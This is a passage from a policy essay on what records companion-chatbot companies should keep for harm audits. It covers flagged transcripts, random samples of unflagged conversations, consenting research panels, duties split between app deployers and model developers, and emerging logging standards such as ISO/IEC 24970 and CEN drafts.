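Auditors need the text of a chatbot's replies to judge them, and automatic labels are a poor substitute for it. When Chu and colleagues checked their language model's labels against those of two human coders, the model had found 80% of follow-up questions but only 29% to 34% of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user to outside help. If a company had kept only those labels, an auditor would conclude that its chatbot rarely referred anyone. The company should therefore keep the full text of flagged conversations for three years, for adults as well as children, though adults should still be able to delete theirs.

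The company also needs to keep a random sample of conversations that nobody flagged, though it can be small. In the earlier example of a service with a million conversations a month, an auditor had to read 35,000 unflagged conversations, with extra weight on those just below the threshold. The same number spread over two years, or about 48 a day, would still be enough to estimate the two-year total of crises to within about 10%. A much larger service would need hardly any more, because precision depends mainly on the size of the sample. An equally precise estimate for minors would require a second sample of about the same size.

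The sample would probably not include the 17-year-old, because at that rate a conversation just below the threshold would have about a 1% chance of selection. The sample would help an auditor estimate how many users like her the system missed, but it would be little help to her parents if she came to harm.

Complaints can partly fill that gap. When a user, parent or teacher complains, the company should immediately pause deletion of that user's conversations until someone has investigated. It should log the date of the complaint, the chatbot's configuration at the time and what it did in response. Adam's Law also requires California's Attorney General to open a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots by January 1, 2028, which will give auditors a second list to compare with the company's own. Complaints can't show how common a harm is, since most people never complain.

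The deletion log doesn't need to include the user's code, but it should also record whether each conversation's risk score was low, near the threshold or above it, so that an auditor can compare deleted conversations with surviving ones.

### What 30-day deletion does to a two-year audit

Suppose a company deletes each conversation after 30 days, and its auditor arrives on the last day of a two-year audit cycle. The auditor can read conversations from at most 30 of the 730 days, or about 4%. If the classifier missed 150 crises a month, as in the earlier example, it missed about 3,600 over the two years, and the company has already deleted the text of about 3,450 of them.

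The surviving month of conversations may also be unusual, because the company knows when the auditor is coming and could lower its risk threshold six weeks earlier. If it had launched a more affectionate voice in the tenth month, the auditor would have no conversations from before the launch or from the year after it. Rows of data would at least show that the configuration had changed and that sessions had grown longer, but not what the chatbot had begun to tell people.

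The auditor could visit every month, but that would be expensive. If the company instead set aside the daily sample of 48, the auditor would have some conversations from all 730 days, and the company could still delete more than 99% of the unflagged text on its usual schedule.

At ChatGPT, the 4% limit would apply only to chats that users had deleted.

### Which records each side would accept

Nobody has put this list to the people who disagree about record keeping, but their arguments suggest how they would answer.

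| Record | Full histories | Serious risk only | Measurements only | Quick deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User code | Yes, permanent | For flagged users | Yes, temporary | No |
| Times, age bracket, memory setting | Yes | For flagged users | Yes | As totals |
| Configuration record, with classifier version and threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk scores | Yes | For flagged users | Yes | As totals |
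| Safety events and referral taps | Yes | Yes | Yes | As totals |
| Flagged transcripts | Yes | Yes | No | If the user agrees |
| Random unflagged transcripts | Yes | No | A few, with consent | If the user agrees |
| Complaints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without user codes |
| Panel of linked histories | Yes | No | Labels, not text | Yes, if voluntary |

The configuration record should be the easiest to agree on, because it contains no information about users. Complaints are almost as easy, since the people who send them want the company to read them. The deletion log also protects privacy, because it is evidence that the company deleted what it promised to delete.

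Defenders of quick deletion would object most to storing user codes with risk scores, because together they show who seemed suicidal and when. An insurer or an ex-husband's lawyer might want that information even without the text. Defenders of deletion would accept weekly totals, but an auditor can't sample from totals. Supporters of measurement would accept storing the codes and scores, at least for a while, because they need them to count people. They would rather not keep flagged transcripts, since a company could rate each reply before deleting it. Such ratings don't yet seem reliable enough to justify deleting the transcripts, given the labels that missed two-thirds of pushback and referrals.

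The random sample of unflagged transcripts would draw the most objections. It consists almost entirely of conversations in which nothing went wrong, so people who want to keep only dangerous conversations would see it as a pointless intrusion. But auditors can't answer the first question in the table without it.

The intrusion isn't trivial either. On the service with a million conversations a month, there is roughly a one in four chance that an auditor could read at least one conversation from someone who had 200 over two years. On a service a thousand times larger, the chance would be tiny. A fair compromise would include users in this sample by default and let them opt out. Requiring consent would probably exclude many of the people in crisis whom the sample is meant to find, and a single conversation without a user code reveals much less than a history. The company should also publish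 how many people opt out in each age bracket.

The voluntary panel should appeal to some privacy advocates. Kwesi and colleagues, for example, want short storage by default but would let users choose longer storage. The Center for Humane Technology would presumably want more chat histories than a panel provides, although UK Biobank, which it takes as its model, is also voluntary.

### A panel of consenting users

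A company with 100 million weekly users could invite a random sample of them to let researchers keep their full linked histories. A panel of 1 in 10,000 would have 10,000 people. If only one person in ten agreed, the company would have to invite 100,000.

A panel of this size is a poor way to study crises. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% a week, about 15 panel members would have a conversation showing suicidal intent in a given week, though by chance alone the number could easily be anywhere from 8 to 23. If the classifier missed a tenth of them, the panel would contain one or two missed crises a week. If one member in twenty were a minor, the panel would contain less than one crisis a week among minors.

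The panel is much better for studying dependence, because surveys can measure it in all 10,000 members. Dependence is no easier to find in the logs, since OpenAI's figure for heightened emotional attachment is also 0.15% a week. Suppose the company gave a new memory feature to a random half of the panel and made the other half wait six months. If 5% of those who waited became dependent, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6.3% among those who got the feature.

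*Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), which proposes ways to study emotional conversations over time, recommends measuring people repeatedly, including during periods when they don't use the chatbot, and tracking their contact with human support. The panel should therefore keep surveying people who quit, since the company's logs end when they leave.

#### Finding enough crises

To study crises in linked histories, researchers need many more cases. They could ask another million users to agree in advance to let the company preserve their recent history if a conversation scores near or above the risk threshold. About 1,500 of these users would have a crisis in a typical week, 100 times as many as in the panel. The company would keep nothing extra about users whose conversations never score that high. Because this sampling is uneven, the company would have to record each person's chance of selection.

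Companies should ask for consent in advance so that nobody has to read a consent form during a crisis. But the group would not include people whose scores never rise, even if they were desperate, so the audit would still need the sample of unflagged conversations.

#### Consent and notice

Oduro wants consent for any non-essential use of data to be explicit, specific and revocable, and wants companies to ask again if they expand the use. An invitation to join a panel should explain who may read the conversations, how long researchers will keep them and that a court could order their release. It should also explain that nobody monitors the conversations in real time, because a member might otherwise write about suicide believing that a researcher would see it and send help.

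Members should be able to pause the recording for an evening, leave at any time and have their text deleted. Researchers should count pauses and departures, because people may well leave when they feel worst. The company could also compare members with people who declined, using aggregate figures on age, daily minutes and risk flags. If those who declined had twice as many flags, the panel's results would probably understate harm.

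Teenagers are the hardest group to include. They would have to agree to take part and get a parent's permission, and parents should not get access to the transcripts in return. In California, lawmakers may first have to add research to the permitted uses of children's chatbot data. Until they do, a panel there may have to include only adults, and auditors would have to rely on the samples of single conversations to answer the question about minors.

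### Who keeps the records when the model belongs to another company

When a companion app rents its model from another company, both companies must keep part of the record. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn that developers may update a model without telling anyone, and that outsiders cannot verify which version gave a particular answer.

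The deployer should therefore keep all records about the user: the row of data, the transcripts, the complaints and the deletion log. The developer should keep the exact model version and the settings of any safety filter it applied, and tell the deployer before changing either. If the developer runs its own risk classifier on the app's traffic, it should pass the scores to the deployer.

Both companies should store the same identifier for each reply, and a suitable one may already exist. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, an open-source format that software engineers use to log model calls, includes a unique identifier for each reply. It also has separate fields for the model the app requested and the model that replied, because an app might request "gpt-4" and get a reply from "gpt-4-0613". The format recommends recording the identifier and the model that replied,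 but doesn't require either.

When a companion app runs on another company's model, only one of the two companies needs to keep the text of conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* acknowledges that a "zero data retention" agreement with the model's developer may rule out a full investigation. It need not do so for a companion app, as long as the app's deployer keeps its own copy. The agreement could even improve privacy, since there would be one fewer place from which the conversations could be stolen.

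Guidance for other kinds of AI divides record-keeping in similar ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers of AI agents build the logging tools and that deployers adapt them to their setting. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that companies using AI to hire people check whether their logs record each call to an outside model, along with the model's output and version. Lawmakers could make chatbot deployers responsible for the complete record, so that auditors know whom to ask first, and require developers to supply their part.

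### Lighter duties for small deployers

A small companion app has too few users for its own panel. If an app has 10,000 weekly users, a panel of 1 in 10,000 would have one member. A regulator or university could instead recruit a shared panel from the users of many small apps.

The random sample can also be smaller, although the results will be less precise. Suppose the app has 50,000 conversations a month and its classifier catches 90% of crises. Over two years, the company randomly sets aside 3,000 unflagged conversations, or about four a day. Reading them all would take one person 100 hours. If none contains a missed crisis, the auditor can conclude that the classifier catches more than about 58% of crises. That is enough to detect a very poor classifier but not a mediocre one. The auditor could supplement the sample at little expense by sending test messages from accounts they control.

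A small deployer should still keep the rows of data, configuration record, flagged transcripts, complaints and deletion log from its first day. California's temporary exemption from audits is reasonable given what audits cost, but a later audit will need records that the company can't create after the fact. The developer could make record-keeping easier by supplying the logging software with the model.

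Revenue is also a poor measure of how many people a chatbot might harm. A free app with five million lonely users and little income should have to meet the full duties, perhaps with a shared panel and a subsidized audit.

### What logging standards require

Standards bodies are writing rules for AI logs, but *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither of the two main documents was final in June 2026. One is an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. The other is a European standard that builds on it and is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act's logging duties.

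The November 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires companies to choose which events to log according to risk, explain their choices and document their retention policies. According to its introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log" until the system is running. This is a good argument for the random sample, which doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the risk lies. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what the logs must capture, including error codes, severity levels, times and, where privacy permits, user IDs. On VDE's reading, companies should store logs long term only for legal or regulatory purposes. A deployer that followed the draft could therefore keep detailed records of software failures but delete evidence of emotional harm to users.

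The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is more useful for harm audits. It counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a chatbot's failure to show a crisis line could qualify. Its definition of harm includes psychological interference with a person's fundamental rights. If a harm is irreversible, companies must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. After a suicide, a family may need months to discover that a chatbot was involved, so keeping logs for only 30 days would not be enough.

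Engineers' own conventions cover less of what an auditor needs. OpenTelemetry's format makes recording message text optional because the text is likely to be sensitive. Its field for an evaluation score applies to the model's output, not the user's message. It has no standard fields for an age bracket, a memory setting, a risk threshold or what happened after a referral. A security standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, uses wording that could describe almost any log. It would have companies check that they log AI interactions "with session context and AI-specific telemetry," as quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026).

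*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* comes closest to a full proposal. It recommends that companies store complete inputs and outputs by default, along with times, anonymized user and session codes, and a log of system changes. Companies would keep these records for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation required more time or where incidents were more likely or more severe. This would preserve far more text than the set described here, but probably for a shorter time. It would work well for harm that somebody notices quickly. But an extension that depends on an investigation would come too late for dependence that builds over a year, or for a crisis that nobody noticed, which is why the panel and the random sample are needed.

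The US standards agency NIST has not settled the matter either. It consulted about 200 outside experts and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that best practices for monitoring AI after release are still at an early stage, and it lists who should do the monitoring as an open question.

CEN's draft standard, due for publication in May 2027, would give chatbot companies the clearest instruction on how long to keep logs. But it supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and those rules don't cover most companion chatbots.
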